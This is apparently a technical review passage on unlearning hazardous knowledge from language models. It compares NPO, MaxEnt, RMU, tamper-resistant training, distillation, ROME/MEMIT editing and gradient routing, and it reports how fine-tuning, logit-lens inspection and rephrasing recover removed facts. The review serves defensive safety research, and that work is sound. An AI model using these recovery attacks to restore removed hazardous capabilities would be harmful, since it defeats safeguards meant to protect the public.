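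On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's outputs with those of the comparison model, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. With 10% of the authors to forget, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed while largely preserving general ability. It also passed with 50% and 90% to forget after the researchers adjusted the weights of the NPO and retain terms. In 2024 this was a clear advance over gradient ascent, but a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test didn't detect a difference in outputs. The Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues showed that two models can have almost the same outputs while one of them still holds the knowledge.

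The retain term also helped with forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, the unlearned model became more similar to the comparison model on the forgotten authors, although a weight of 5 made it less similar. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while the NPO term removes the facts. The model then gives fluent, wrong answers, as a model never trained on the authors would. Models they instead trained to reply "I don't know" tended to give that reply to commonsense questions as well.

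### Maximizing entropy

Gradient ascent and NPO make the forget text improbable but do not specify what the model should predict in its place. The method known as MaxEnt does. On forget text, it trains the model to give every token in its vocabulary the same probability. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) writes the forget term as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

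KL(P_t ‖ U) = Σ_j P_t(j) · log( P_t(j) / (1/K) ) = log K − H(P_t)

P_t is the model's prediction at position t, and U is the uniform distribution over the K tokens of the vocabulary. The entropy H(P_t) = −Σ_j P_t(j) · log P_t(j), summed over all K tokens, measures the uncertainty of the prediction. It is 0 when one token has probability 1 and log K when all tokens are equally likely. Since log K is a constant, minimising the divergence of P_t from U is the same as maximising the entropy. The forget term is the average over all positions in the forget text.

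*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) argues that a fixed target makes unlearning more stable and gives the developer control over the outputs, which gradient ascent and NPO do not. But its target is a uniform prediction over the vocabulary, which makes "of" no more likely than the rarest token to follow "a number". A model that reaches this target therefore does far worse on forget text than a filtered model would.

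*BLADE* (2026) sets a less extreme target:

forget term = average over t of max(0, τ · log K − H(P_t))

The developer chooses τ between 0 and 1. Once the entropy at a position reaches the fraction τ of its maximum, that position stops contributing to the update. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and τ = 0.5, this happens when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 179 tokens. The cut-off is needed because plain MaxEnt keeps adjusting predictions that are already close to uniform, which needlessly disturbs representations the model uses for other text. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, by contrast, uses a loss whose gradient persists near the uniform distribution, and presents this as an advantage because training converges faster. Speed is a weak argument if the extra updates damage the rest of the model, especially since this kind of fine-tuning already takes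 little compute.

### Misdirecting internal activations

RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, changes the signal inside the model and leaves the outputs to follow. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, write out its objective in full. In slightly simplified notation it is

L_RMU = E_forget[ mean over t of ‖M_new(t) − c · u‖² ] + α · E_retain[ mean over t of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² ]

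M_new(t) is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the model processes token t. M_old(t) is the same list in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, c sets how far along that direction the target lies, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists.

The forget term pulls the activations for every forget token towards the same point, c · u. That point is unrelated to the text, so the later layers receive a signal they cannot use. The retain term keeps the activations for retain text near their original values. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains that the developer draws u once, before fine-tuning, then keeps it fixed. In Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters that many of these studies use, the chosen layer is layer 7, fairly early in the stack. Tian and Zhou object that this choice is based on results, without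 a theory of which layer is right.

Before adopting a random direction, Li and colleagues prompted the original model as a novice and as an expert in a subject such as bioterrorism, and used the difference between the two sets of activations as the direction. They updated only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to apply the method to a model with 34 billion parameters. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and cybersecurity as retain data, but general Wikipedia text worked better because texts close to the hazardous subject could teach it to the model again. The retain term therefore did not directly protect the fields closest to the forget set, which a developer would most want to protect. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

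In 2024, Li and colleagues described RMU as state of the art. It lowered WMDP scores and, by their account, maintained general capabilities in areas such as biology and computer science. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that an RMU model can misbehave when an otherwise harmless question contains just one token from the forget data. The paper compares such tokens to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a model and can set off with a particular input.

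Researchers now use RMU mainly as a baseline for newer methods. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) scored lower than RMU on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. These results come from Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5, two small models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how either method would perform on a current commercial model.

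The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods involve tradeoffs between practicality, completeness and robustness. Another survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026), found that reported results depend on how researchers construct the target, which data they retain and how they test for recovery, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. For a developer who wants to remove a capability, poor robustness is the most serious weakness. Tian and Zhou found that RMU lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on ten examples, and Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt.

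### Training against simulated attacks

Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it at will, so an unlearning method offers little protection if a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse it. One response is to include this attack in the training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

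TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, such as one of the unlearning methods above. The training program then repeats a cycle. It simulates an attack by fine-tuning the current model for several steps on material that would restore the hazardous knowledge. It measures how well the attack worked and computes the gradient that would have made it work less well. After averaging this gradient over several different attacks, it applies the result to the model as it was before the attacks, together with a gradient that preserves general ability. The objective is

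minimise over θ: λ_TR · E_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the parameters after a simulated attack, L_TR is a loss that is low when the attack has failed, and the two λ's are weights. L_retain combines the ordinary loss on retain text with the distance between the model's activations and their values before this training. Computing the exact gradient would mean backpropagating through every step of the simulated attack, which takes a lot of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack's change to the parameters as constant and use the gradient at attack(θ).

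The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Training to maximise the attacker's cross-entropy taught the model to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker soon recovered and the loss stayed low from then on. Training to maximise entropy eventually made the attack fail at every step. Gradient ascent therefore has a second weakness here, besides its tendency to diverge. A high loss at the start of an attack satisfies the objective without stopping the attack.

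Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which the training had not included. They added some of the attacks after finding that these broke earlier versions of the method. They reported that TAR was far more resistant than 12 earlier safeguards at a similar level of general ability, and that its resistance held for hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They did not consider attacks through prompts, or attackers with a significant share of the original training compute.

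TAR's objective rewards making a capability hard to restore by fine-tuning, whether or not the knowledge remains in the model's weights. Its protection therefore depends on how well the simulated attacks represent real ones. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and another defence and found them susceptible to simple attacks.

### Distilling an unlearned model

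Lee and colleagues took a different approach and discarded the old weights. In their Korean experiment, they also trained a new network with random initial weights to match the English-only model's outputs. This network then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model had learned to match the same outputs, so it must have relearned Korean faster because of what its weights already held.

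Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues turned the finding into a method called Unlearn-and-Distill. The developer first suppresses the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the suppressed model into a randomly initialised student of the same design, using unlabelled training text. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it cannot acquire knowledge of the forget set if that knowledge no longer affects those outputs.

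The tests used models with 100 million parameters, with GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU as the unlearning step. In one setting, the models had to keep English and lose Korean. In the other, they had to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division. The distilled students relearned the missing ability much more slowly than their unlearned teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. But the method cannot make up for a poor teacher. On arithmetic, the MaxEnt teacher kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and had 1.3% on multiplication and division. The RMU teacher had 62% and 6.8%, and distilling it worked less well.

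A student with random weights needs a long training run of its own. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

θ_suppressed stands for the parameters after unlearning, and N for random values of the kind that developers use to initialise a new network. In this formula α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α and β both at 1 it is a new random network. The damaged model then learns from the suppressed one until it regains 95% of its performance on the retain set or has gone through the training data once. More damage made the removal more robust and the repair longer. For Korean, even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably, whereas arithmetic needed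 at least 0.55.

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with full retraining on perfectly filtered data. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of the filtered model while using 60 to 80% of the compute and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The saving on labels is more impressive, since labelling is the main obstacle to filtering. The saving on compute applies only to developers who already have the original model, because anyone else would have to train that model first. It may also be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because Lee and colleagues counted training steps, and a distillation step usually takes more compute than an ordinary one because the teacher model has to process the text too.

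At this setting, the method loses the main attraction of fine-tuning, which is that it takes much less compute than the original training. Lee and colleagues respond that developers often distil their models anyway to get smaller ones that cost less to run. A developer who already plans to do this could remove the capability before distilling, with little additional compute.

The results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, and tested it on WMDP. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning on biology and cybersecurity, across seven kinds of attack. But it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers think they trained the student too little, because they could distil on only 0.015% as much text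 as the model's original training used. They expect a developer with the original data and more compute to do better, which is plausible given the results on the small models, but they did not test it at that scale.

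## Unlearning by editing located weights

Model editing changes only the few weights that seem to carry a fact or skill, whereas distilling an unlearned model replaces weights throughout the network. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, considered editing the most promising way to delete sensitive information, because once a fact is gone from the weights, nobody can recover it by prompting the model or by downloading it and inspecting its internal signals. They then tested two leading editing methods and found that both often left the fact recoverable.

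Researchers developed most of these methods to correct facts. To unlearn a fact instead, a developer edits the model to refuse to answer or to make the answer improbable.

### Finding a fact

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it together with causal tracing, a way of locating facts. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run records every activation. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". The third adds the same noise but restores one of the recorded activations. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that activation carried information about the fact.

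Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

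### A rank-one edit

ROME treats an MLP's down-projection, the matrix W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the list of neuron activations that a subject's name produces. The value Wk is the MLP's output, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. The edit must map the subject's key k\* to a new value v\* while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible:

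minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k\* = v\*

The columns of K are the existing keys, and those of V are their values. The solution is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*), with C = KKᵀ

The bracket v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the old one. The factor C⁻¹k\* steers the change away from directions that are common among other keys. Nobody can list all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning it is one column multiplied by one row.

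ROME obtains k\* by averaging the subject's activations when it follows each of 50 short random texts. It finds v\* by gradient descent on the MLP's output at the subject's last token, without changing any weights. The optimisation favours an output that makes the model give the new answer, and penalises changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a".

Suppose an MLP has two neurons and two outputs, and W is [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so each value equals its key. The existing keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1), which makes C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]]. The subject has the key (1, 1), and the second number of its value carries the fact to be removed, so v\* is (1, 0). The gap is then (0, −1), C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and the denominator is 1.25. The edited matrix is

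W′ = [[1, 0], [−0.2, 0.2]]

ROME meets the target exactly, but the subject with key (0, 1) loses most of its second number because its key overlaps with the edited one. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves more room to keep keys apart.

A developer who wants to change many facts needs a method that handles them together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME for this purpose and called the result MEMIT. Its update to one layer is

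Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys to edit, R contains the differences between their new and old values, and C₀ is a weighted estimate of KKᵀ for the existing keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the edited weights to produce the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new values. The table applies both formulas to the example, with C₀ equal to C.

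| Key | Value before | After ROME | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited subject (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.44) |
| Other subject (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −0.4) | (2, −0.22) |
| Other subject (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.56) |

MEMIT does less damage here but leaves almost half of the number it was supposed to remove. It spreads each edit over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the same edits were made with ROME, one after another, GPT-J gave the new answer only 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

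MEMIT also has problems when edits are made one by one, as they would be for deletion requests. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes an experiment with 2,000 successive edits to GPT-J. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT, but under both methods the edits increasingly changed neighbouring facts.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

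ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and editing each one at nine layers. If location mattered, edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing found the fact.

They did not find that edits worked better in the layers where tracing located a fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last. The researchers also tried erasing facts by making the true answer less probable, where location might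 be expected to matter more. Across all their variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. This helps a developer who wants to correct an answer, but the original fact may remain in the unedited layers, which is a problem if the goal is to remove it. Their results don't show that facts have no location. Causal tracing follows information through activations, and they argue that this is a different question from which weights to change. They tested only short English statements, on models no larger than GPT-J.

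### What remains after an edit

Patil and colleagues looked directly for traces of deleted facts. They took 587 facts that GPT-J knew, all from CounterFact, a standard dataset for testing edits, and deleted each one separately by making a meaningless word the new answer. The edits worked by the usual measures, since the new answer became highly probable and accuracy on other facts fell by less than one percentage point.

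Their attacks collected up to 20 candidate answers and succeeded if the deleted answer was among them. An attacker might be able to try 20 passwords, for example. Two attacks used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to show which tokens are most probable at that point. One collected these tokens, and the other looked for tokens whose probability rose or fell sharply between layers. A third attack rephrased the question and needed no access to the weights.

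After ROME, inspecting the intermediate layers recovered up to 38% of the facts, and rephrasing recovered 29%. An attacker with only one guess could still succeed 18% of the time. MEMIT did worse, with 89% recovery on zsRE, a set of short questions and answers. These figures overstate how much knowledge survived because they include lucky guesses. For example, a model that never learned which country a university is in could still include the right one in a list of 20. However, 89% recovery is hard to explain by guessing alone.

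The best defence extended the edit to maximise the entropy of predictions at intermediate layers as well as the final one. With ROME on CounterFact, the two attacks on these layers then succeeded about 2% of the time, but rephrasing the question still worked 28% of the time. Including rephrased questions in the edit helped only when the attacker used exactly the same wording. More aggressive edits made rephrasing less successful, but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

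These experiments date from 2023 and used older models. A 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, still cites earlier evidence of this kind to argue that editing and gradient-based unlearning can both leave knowledge in the model. ROME edits can also leave a detectable trace. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the rank-one form of the update can help identify which layer a developer edited, and the edited matrix can help identify the relation involved, such as a person's employer. These traces may help an attacker find the fact that the edit was meant to hide.

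### Newer editors as unlearning methods

Later editing methods do less damage to the rest of the model. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five editing methods with standard unlearning methods. The edits replaced the correct answer with a refusal such as "I don't know". In one test, the model had to forget 40 of the facts it had learned in its original training. The other test used 20 facts from invented contracts, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The scores below are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They measure how much of the correct answer the model still gave, from 0 to 1. A good method scores low on forgotten facts and high on retained ones.

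| Method | Original facts: forgotten | Original facts: retained | Fine-tuned facts: forgotten | Fine-tuned facts: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

ROME and MEMIT severely damaged the model in both tests. AlphaEdit refines MEMIT by restricting each edit to directions that should leave existing knowledge unchanged. It best balanced forgetting and retention on the original facts, but on the fine-tuned ones it also erased most of what the model should have kept. The ranking also depended on the model. On Mistral-7B, WISE reduced the score on the original facts it was meant to remove to 0.05, but the score on those it was meant to keep fell to 0.13.

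Because many questions can share one refusal, the researchers also tried joining several questions into a single edit. They report that this let ROME and MEMIT outperform all the unlearning baselines on longer lists of facts. They also improved the method by having the model write a refusal tailored to each question, which may have helped the edit carry over to rephrased versions.

Li, Wang and colleagues justify using refusals as edit targets by arguing that an instruction-tuned model should express ignorance about things it has never seen. But a model can refuse and still hold the knowledge. WISE, for example, stores its edits in a side memory. The weights outside that memory presumably still hold the original fact, so anyone who can remove the side memory could recover the fact.

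In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) found similarly mixed results with ROME, WISE and IKE. With targets designed for unlearning, editing produced better forgetting than the baselines in some settings, but it was still hard to define what to forget without damaging the model's overall performance. Editing methods have nevertheless become common baselines, and *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) includes ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

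### Scoring and pruning neurons

A developer can also score each neuron by its connection to the unwanted material, then either set the highest-scoring neurons to zero (pruning) or weaken their outputs.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, learn the scores by training. Their method, NeuMuter, multiplies each MLP neuron's output by a number between 0 and 1:

MLP output = Σ mᵢ · aᵢ · vᵢ

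Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, vᵢ is its column in the down-projection, and mᵢ is its mask value. Training changes only the mask values and leaves the model's weights frozen. The objective raises the loss on the forget text and pushes as many mask values as possible towards 1, so that few neurons change. It also preserves the model's predictions on copies of the forget text in which another language model has replaced some of the words. These copies keep the grammar but lose the specific content, so preserving predictions on them discourages weakening neurons that serve language in general.

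NeuMuter then applies only the lowest mask values, which affect about 1% of the MLP neurons. Hou and colleagues weaken these neurons instead of deleting them because the neurons also respond to unrelated text. In tests on memorised passages, a model with 2.7 billion parameters lost only 0.1% of its average accuracy on text classification and none of its score on dialogue tasks, while gradient ascent lowered the dialogue score by almost 7%. The method needs no retain set, which is useful when a developer no longer has the training data. But weakening a neuron's output leaves its weights in place, so anyone who can edit the model can turn the output up again.

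Pruning removes weights, but the concept may return through the neurons that remain. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied models that label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, pruned the top half, and retrained the models on the labelling task. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed as follows across all kinds of names.

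| Model and pruning | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

As DistilBERT relearned place names after pruning, the neurons most responsive to them shifted from its last layer towards the middle. One neuron that had originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" after retraining. Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons with related meanings are primed to take over a pruned concept, but caution that the link is not firmly established.

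The models did recover, but this is weak evidence that knowledge survived the pruning. They had first learned the task in three epochs on the same data, so relearning it in two is not remarkably fast. Lo and colleagues did not compare them with a model that had never learned place names. The scoring also did not clearly identify the neurons that mattered most, because pruning random neurons in DistilGPT2 did more harm than pruning the top-ranked ones. The experiment does show that a model can relearn a concept after losing the neurons most associated with it.

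### Moving knowledge into new neurons

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) combine features of editing and gradient masking. Their method adds new neurons to a finished model, tries to move the unwanted knowledge into them, and then deletes those neurons. They developed it for image classifiers trained on corrupted data, where the developer has found only some of the bad examples.

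After adding the new neurons, REM uses NPO to make the original network forget the known bad examples. This damages the network's general accuracy, so REM then trains the whole enlarged network on all the data. During this training, the original neurons are active for every image. The known bad examples all share one fixed selection of new neurons, while each remaining image gets its own random selection. REM keeps applying NPO to the original neurons, which pushes the corrupted pattern into the shared selection. After training, the developer deletes all the new neurons.

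The forgetting step must come first because, as Schoepf and colleagues point out, knowledge will not move into new neurons on its own when it is easier for the network to keep using the old ones. Gradient masking avoids this problem by assigning neurons before the network learns the knowledge.

The researchers tested random wrong labels, swaps between two classes, and a visual trigger that made the model choose a particular label. They corrupted 1,000 images and identified between 10% and 100% of them for each method. On average, REM's model correctly labeled 81% of the corrupted images, compared with 65% for NPO alone and 54% for a model retrained without the identified images. Retraining did badly because the unidentified corrupted images were still in the data. REM and retraining both had about 90% accuracy on clean images.

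Redirection contributed less than these comparisons suggest. When Schoepf and colleagues replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set but continued to use NPO, accuracy on the corrupted images fell only from 81% to 77%. They did not test language models, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish removal from suppression.

### Finding a location or choosing one

Editing appears to be a weaker approach than gradient masking because the developer must find where ordinary training has put the knowledge, instead of choosing the location before training. The failure of causal tracing to guide edits supports this view, as do the results of Potion, an earlier method that Schoepf and colleagues tested. Potion finds and weakens the parameters most important to the forget set. It worked well on visual triggers, which a few neurons may encode, but ruined the model when the bad examples had nothing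 in common. Locating knowledge works best when it is already concentrated, and gradient masking concentrates it deliberately.

Some of editing's failures have causes other than location, however. In the experiments by Patil and colleagues, changing one matrix with a better objective hid most deleted facts from both attacks on the intermediate layers. The attack that still worked used different wording, so the main remaining problem was that the edit did not cover reworded inputs. Choosing a location in advance also has limits, since GRAM still leaves some restricted knowledge in its core.

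A more serious limitation for removing a whole capability is that ROME and MEMIT need a subject, a relation and an answer for every edit. A developer can specify these for a person's employer, but not for everything that makes a model competent in virology. Gradient masking needs only labels on documents, so the developer does not have to list the facts and skills they contain. Editing is better suited to deleting one fact from a model already in use, because gradient masking would require a new training run.

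None of these studies compares editing with gradient masking on the same data. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with RMU, and Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with MaxEnt. The evidence that masking is stronger than editing is therefore indirect, and much of it compares editing single facts in older models with masking whole subjects in models trained for the purpose.

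## How much is removed in training experiments, and at what cost

The cleanest way to measure removal is to train several models from scratch on the same text, handle the unwanted part differently in each, and compare their losses immediately after deleting the removable parameters. The comparison includes a model trained on all the text, which shows how much capability there was to remove, and one trained with the unwanted text filtered out, which shows how much of that capability filtering removes. Shilov and colleagues ran such an experiment with SGTM, and Roland and colleagues ran several with GRAM.

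### Biology on Wikipedia

The SGTM experiment used English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Shilov and colleagues labelled each article with its highest-scoring topic from Wikipedia's own 64-topic classifier. The biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. The weak filter removed only these. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which were the most likely to contain biology under another label. The models had 254 million parameters, and the reported losses are averages over three runs.

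Before measuring the losses, the researchers calibrated every model's output scores. They added one adjustable number to the score of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and tuned these numbers to minimise

forget loss + 100 · retain loss

The weight of 100 stops the adjustment from worsening the model's performance on retain text. Each number is the same in every context, so calibration can correct how often the model predicts a word overall but can't improve its predictions of where the word appears. The filtered models went through the same procedure, with biology text they had never trained on.

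The researchers then converted the losses into compute penalties. A negative penalty means that the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model trained with more computation.

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

After SGTM, the model predicted biology about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computation, compared with 5% and 4% for the two filters. The ranking of the three methods is more reliable than the gaps between them, because the 1% figure falls outside the range of the models used to estimate the curve.

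SGTM could beat filtering, the intended benchmark, in this experiment because the labels covered whole articles. A biography of a naturalist can teach biology without being labeled as biology. With the weak filter, all the parameters trained on such an article stay in the model, whereas with SGTM the article trains the whole network, including the part that the developer later deletes. Shilov and colleagues do not expect SGTM to beat a filter with perfect labels, and their experiments with deliberately missing labels test this explanation more directly.

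The three methods differ most on the related sciences. SGTM kept much more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strict filter and still removed more biology. Its advantage over the weak filter is less clear, because it removed only a little more biology and lost far more of the related sciences. A developer worried about the last few per cent of biology might accept that loss, but one who mainly wants a good medical model would not. Some loss is unavoidable, since even the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, had a 7% penalty on the related sciences. A filter that caught all the biology would presumably have a larger one.

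SGTM moderately raised the losses of many tokens in the biology test articles and did not produce a long tail of extreme losses. The researchers plotted the losses of individual tokens to check this, because a high average loss could also come from a few tokens with extreme losses while the rest of the model's biology knowledge remained intact.

A repeat of the experiment used "Military and Warfare" as the forget set and history, biography and transportation as the related subjects. SGTM again had the higher forget loss at any given retain loss, and again finished training with a higher retain loss than the filtered models. The method's advantage is therefore not specific to biology, although both tests used the same encyclopaedia and classifier.

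### What SGTM costs on other subjects

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they trained on more history, geography and culture during the steps in which the baseline trained on biology. The strict filter removed more text, so its model gained more.

The size of the gain is harder to explain. Leaving out 3.7% of the tokens makes room for only about 4% more of the other data, but the weak filter produced a 10% gain. The filtered model may also benefit from not having to store biology in a network of limited size. Some of the difference may also be error, since a curve fitted to four models could easily be off by a few points.

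The same uncertainty applies to SGTM's own penalty on general knowledge, which Shilov and colleagues give as 5% in their results but 6% in their introduction and their summary of the penalties. The difference hardly matters, but both figures compare SGTM with a model trained on everything, which a developer who has decided to remove biology will not release. That developer's alternative to SGTM is a filtered model. On general knowledge, the weakly filtered model did as well as the baseline would with 110% of the computation, and SGTM did as well as the baseline would with 95%. SGTM therefore got about 86% as much out of the same number of steps as the weak filter did, and 83% as much as the strict filter.

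The design causes part of this drop in performance, because the parameters that are kept are not trained on 3.7% of the tokens, including the ordinary English in those articles.

Filtering can also be more precise than it was in this comparison. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filter single tokens instead of whole documents. One version, loss masking, keeps the unwanted tokens as context but discards the gradients from predicting them. The other replaces those tokens with a placeholder, which hides them completely but leaves gaps in the text. *DETER* (2026), a paper on making models harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes, summarises their finding that token filtering balances forgetting and retaining better than document filtering, and works better as models grow. Shilov and colleagues did not include a token filter. It would be a stronger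 baseline for SGTM than either of their filters, because it can remove a paragraph of biology from a medical article and keep the rest.

### Topics in children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on two million short children's stories, each written by a language model and labelled with one of 48 topics. The restricted domains were the first four topics in alphabetical order: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The other 44 topics were the core data. The model had 26 million parameters. In each block, the core MLP had 1,856 neurons and each module had 192, so a block with one module on had 2,048 neurons, the same as in an ordinary model.

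For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models from scratch, one on the core data alone and four on the core data plus one restricted topic. A single GRAM model had to imitate all five through its switches. The researchers report three compute ratios. "Core" refers to the general data, "retain" to restricted domains the model should keep, and "forget" to those it should lack.

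GRAM scored 0.94 on core, 0.95 on retain and 0.77 on forget, averaged over the five configurations. The filtered models scored 0.96, 0.96 and 0.78. These differences are no larger than the uncertainty from three runs of each method.

The filtered models did no better than the forget ratio of 0.77 on these stories, which share most of their language. Roland and colleagues report that, with all its modules off, GRAM scored 0.61 on deadlines, 0.69 on aliens, 0.85 on cultural traditions and 0.90 on bygone eras, and that the filtered model was within 0.03 on each. A model trained without any stories about bygone eras can predict one almost as well as a model trained on thousands of them.

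The researchers also compared how the models continued a story in which a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside his home. GRAM wrote about a small, glowing alien in the yard when its alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The filtered model trained without alien stories also wrote about a robot. Both robot stories were coherent and lacked only the alien theme, but this is a single example.

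GRAM also worked with more topics. When the researchers raised the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20 and held their combined share of the training text at 20%, the core ratio stayed near 0.88 and the retain ratio near 0.90. The forget ratio stayed between 0.65 and 0.74, rising modestly as the number of topics grew and each topic's module had less text to learn from.

### Four dual-use domains

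The larger experiment used models with 800 million parameters and text closer to what a developer would worry about. The core data were 13.4 billion tokens of educational web text, 2.4 billion tokens of code and 160 million tokens of general scientific papers. The restricted domains were research papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general papers served as a control. Without them, a model might do badly on virology papers only because it had never seen a citation or a section heading.

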